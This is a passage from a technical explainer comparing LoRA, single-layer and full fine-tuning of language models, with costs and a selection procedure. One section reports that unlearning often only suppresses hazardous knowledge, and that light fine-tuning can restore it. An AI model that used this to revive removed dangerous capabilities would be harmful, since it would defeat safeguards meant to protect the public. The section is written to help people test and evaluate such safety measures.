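LoRA can also fall short of full fine-tuning. Schulman found that in some cases it did worse with large batches, and raising the rank didn't help. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites earlier tests on Llama 2 7B in which ranks 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning in both instruction tuning and continued pretraining. Rank 256 closed the gap only in instruction tuning. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), however, LoRA at higher ranks matched full fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on questions about recent events.

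The least favorable result for LoRA comes from *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), which used 2,700 conversations to train Qwen3-8B to handle insurance claims. A language model judge scored task success at 4.47 for full fine-tuning and 2.10 for LoRA at rank 128. Capacity can't easily explain the gap, since LoRA at that rank could store hundreds of millions of bits. The learning rate might explain it, because Schulman found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning, and at about fifteen times in short runs. Comparing the two methods fairly therefore requires tuning each one separately.

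### What the choice depends on

Targeted fine-tuning is better suited to small datasets than to large ones. With a few dozen or a few hundred labeled examples, training the whole model can overwrite useful features, as it did in Lee and colleagues' image classifiers, and freezing most of the model protects them. But a small update lacks the capacity to absorb hundreds of millions of tokens of new material.

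It also matters whether the model can already do the task some of the time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that in GRPO, a group of answers that all receive the same reward provides no training signal, because none of them beats the group's average. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, eight answers will include at least one correct one 57% of the time. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, that falls to 0.8%, and nearly all the computation is wasted. Sampling a few answers before training shows whether reinforcement learning will have a training signal. If it will, training a single layer may be enough.

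Teaching a model an ability it lacks usually takes worked examples and a larger update. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a partial exception, in which reinforcement learning taught a model behaviors it had almost never produced. The reward had to be accurate and dense, meaning that it gave frequent feedback, including on answers that weren't fully correct. Such a reward also carries more information per answer, which weakens the argument that a tiny update can hold all of it.

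Training a single layer works best when the fault is narrow and its place in the computation is known. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) describes such a fault in Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its stack of layers several times in a loop before answering. With LoRA at layer 6, active only in the last of four loops, the model could work through 21.6 lines of a problem. With LoRA at layer 20 in the same loop, it learned the answer format but reached only 2.6 lines, compared with 2.5 without training. The middle layers do the computation for this task, so a correction at layer 20 comes too late for them to use. When the layer 20 correction ran in every loop, the middle layers could use it on the next pass, and the model reached at least 24 lines.

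How much of the model's other behavior must be preserved is a separate question from where the skill is. Freezing most of the weights limits side effects, and in *CircuitKIT* (2026) a random mask limited them about as well as a circuit. LoRA may have a similar effect. For a simplified one-layer model, *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) derives a rank-dependent upper limit on how far the model's predictions can drift.

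The training method matters too. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained one model on the same mathematics problems, once with supervised training on worked examples and once with reinforcement learning. Supervised training improved mathematics more but did more damage to general knowledge. It also changed the middle layers' MLPs more, and the researchers suspect this caused the damage. If so, the middle layers, which did best in many of the single-layer experiments, could also be the riskiest to train on worked examples.

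### What one layer saves in memory

Consider a model with 32 layers of about 218 million parameters each. They add up to 7.0 billion, and the token embeddings and final matrix bring the total to about 8.0 billion. *ZeRO* (2019) gives the usual way of counting the memory for each trained parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
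- 8 bytes for two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimizer

That makes 16 bytes for a trained parameter. A frozen one needs only the first 2. So the totals, before counting activations, are

full training: 16 × 8.0 billion = 128 GB

one layer: 2 × 7.8 billion + 16 × 0.218 billion ≈ 19 GB

Limited memory is a reason to avoid full training, but it doesn't favor training one layer over using LoRA on every layer. Full training needs several high-end processors, while one layer can be trained on a single good processor. LoRA at rank 16 on every layer takes only about 17 GB.

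Other methods shrink the gap further. *M+Adam* (2026) calculates that a version of Adam that stores everything at low precision needs 8 bytes per parameter, which would bring full training down to 64 GB. *BAdam* (2024) trains one block of the model at a time until it has trained them all. By its formula, a model with M billion parameters in D blocks needs 2M + 16M/D gigabytes, or 20 GB here if each layer is a block. Someone with enough memory to train one layer can therefore train all of them in turn.

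Fine-tuning only a circuit may not save any memory. If the gradient-masking program shown earlier stores a gradient and Adam's averages for every weight, the total is still 128 GB. To save memory, the program has to store them only for the selected weights.

### What it saves in compute

If running one layer forward takes 1 unit of work, going backward takes 1 unit to pass the gradient through the layer and 1 unit to compute the gradients of its weights. Training all 32 layers therefore takes 3 × 32 = 96 units per step, ignoring the final matrix.

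Training only layer 16 still requires a full forward pass, which takes 32 units. Passing the gradient back through the 15 layers above takes another 15, and layer 16 itself takes up to 2. The total is up to 49 units, about half of a full step. Training only the last layer would take about a third of a full step, and training only the first would take about two-thirds. Schulman calculates that LoRA on all layers takes a little over two-thirds, because it skips most of the work on weight gradients.

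Measured training times follow the same pattern. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with LoRA on only five layers. Training was 64% faster than with LoRA on all layers when the five were near the output, and 45% faster when they were near the input. The 45% speedup is larger than expected from the unit count, probably because each LoRA correction adds small operations that processors handle inefficiently. In GPT-2 Medium, choosing layers near the output instead of the input also cut peak memory by about 56%, because the program didn't have to store activations for the layers below. However, the layers that took the least time and memory to train were often poor choices for accuracy.

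Freezing layers saves less time in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them, and freezing doesn't speed up generation. Gholipour and colleagues measured sampling at 49% to 58% of the time per step, and they cite earlier measurements of 70%, 85% and over 90%. Halving the time spent on everything else would shorten a step by 15% if sampling takes 70% of it, and by 5% if sampling takes 90%.

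In RL post-training, faster sampling can save more time than targeted fine-tuning. In speculative decoding, a faster process guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that this cut the time per step by 26% to 29% with no visible change in accuracy. Sampling had taken 65% to 72% of the time, so halving the time spent on everything else would have saved at most 18%.

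### What the search for a layer costs

The ablation sweep in the earlier example uses 33,000 forward passes, which take as much compute as training the whole model once on 11,000 examples of the same length. Training each of the 32 layers separately on those examples would take about as much compute as training the whole model 16 times. The sweep takes longer if the model has to write out its answers, but so does testing the model after each training experiment.

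Each later run that trains only layer 16 saves about half a full run, so it would take about 32 of them to make up for the 16-run search. In reinforcement learning with 70% of the time spent on sampling, the search is equivalent to about 27 full runs and each later run saves 15%, so it would take more than 180. Zhang and colleagues found similar layer rankings across tasks in Qwen models, which makes it reasonable to start with a middle layer and skip the search. The exact layer may not matter much, since four neighboring layers in Jia and colleagues' robot model learned at a similar pace.

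The table compares the options for the 8-billion-parameter model. Memory excludes activations, and compute excludes sampling.

| What to train | Weights trained | Memory | Compute per step | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 8.0 billion | 128 GB | 100% | Large datasets; abilities the model lacks | Most memory, and often the most damage to other abilities |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 44 million | 17 GB | Just over 67% | Small and medium-sized datasets; reinforcement learning | Falls behind when the data exceed its capacity |
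| One middle layer | 218 million | 19 GB | About 50% | Reinforcement learning on an existing ability; a fault in a known place | Often well behind in supervised training |
| Five middle layers | 1.1 billion | 31 GB | About 57% | Few examples, with other abilities to protect | The best group varies with the model and task |
| A circuit with 1% of the weights | 80 million | 17 GB, or 128 GB with simple masking | 67% to 100% | Very selective changes; testing a mechanism | Little evidence that it beats a random choice |

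### Suppressing a behavior without removing it

A narrow update leaves nearly all of the model unchanged, which helps when adding a skill but is risky when removing one. A change in one layer can outweigh other layers' support for a dangerous answer without removing that support, as in Hase and colleagues' account of fact editing. The model then passes the developer's tests, but a little further training or an unusual prompt may bring the answer back.

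*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models whose developers had used unlearning methods to make them forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Low scores on questions about a topic therefore don't show that a model has lost the knowledge.

Anthropic had more success with GRAM, a method that gives each hazardous subject its own module during training. In experiments with models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as never training on the material, without harming general performance. An unlearning technique applied after ordinary training only suppressed the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning restored it. GRAM makes the knowledge settle in a known place, whereas researchers using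 ablation on an ordinary model have to search afterwards for a place that may not exist.

Anyone using targeted training for safety should therefore try to undo it by fine-tuning the altered model on a small amount of related material, and record how quickly the unwanted behavior returns. If the behavior returns much faster than a model without the underlying knowledge could learn it, the update only suppressed it.

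### A procedure for choosing

The following steps put the simplest option first and give the targeted one a fair test.

1. Set a target score, list the abilities the model has to keep, and decide how much loss in each is acceptable. Divide the examples into three sets, for training, choosing a method and final testing.
2. Sample at least eight answers to each of a few hundred problems from the untrained model. If some are right, reinforcement learning with a small update is an option. If none are, plan on worked examples and a larger update.
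3. Train LoRA on the attention and MLP matrices of every layer, starting with about ten times the learning rate for full training. If it reaches the target and keeps the listed abilities, stop here.
4. Otherwise, run an ablation sweep on the task and check that the top layer is a real bottleneck. Choose that layer, one layer near the middle, and three others at random.
5. Train each of the five alone on the same data, with its own learning rate and at least three random seeds. To test a circuit, use random masks with the same number and kind of components in each layer.
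6. Keep the layer that ablation chose only if it clearly beats the random layers. It should also match LoRA on all layers, or protect an ability that LoRA harmed.
7. Run the final test once, on the winner. If the purpose was to remove a behavior, try to restore it with a little fine-tuning.

Step 5 takes 15 runs, which use about as much compute as seven or eight full fine-tuning runs. Running all 15 makes sense if many later runs will use the result or if the listed abilities are valuable enough. For a single fine-tune, one seed per layer is a reasonable first test.

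The search should stop when the best candidate's lead over the random layers is no larger than chance would produce. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a lead of less than 2 points could easily be luck. Even a clear lead over three random layers doesn't show that ablation is a good way to choose, because a layer picked blindly would beat all three a quarter of the time. If no candidate has a clear lead, the better choice is LoRA on all layers or the middle layer, whichever harms the listed abilities less. If neither reaches the target, the remaining compute should go to better data or full training rather than a sixth layer.
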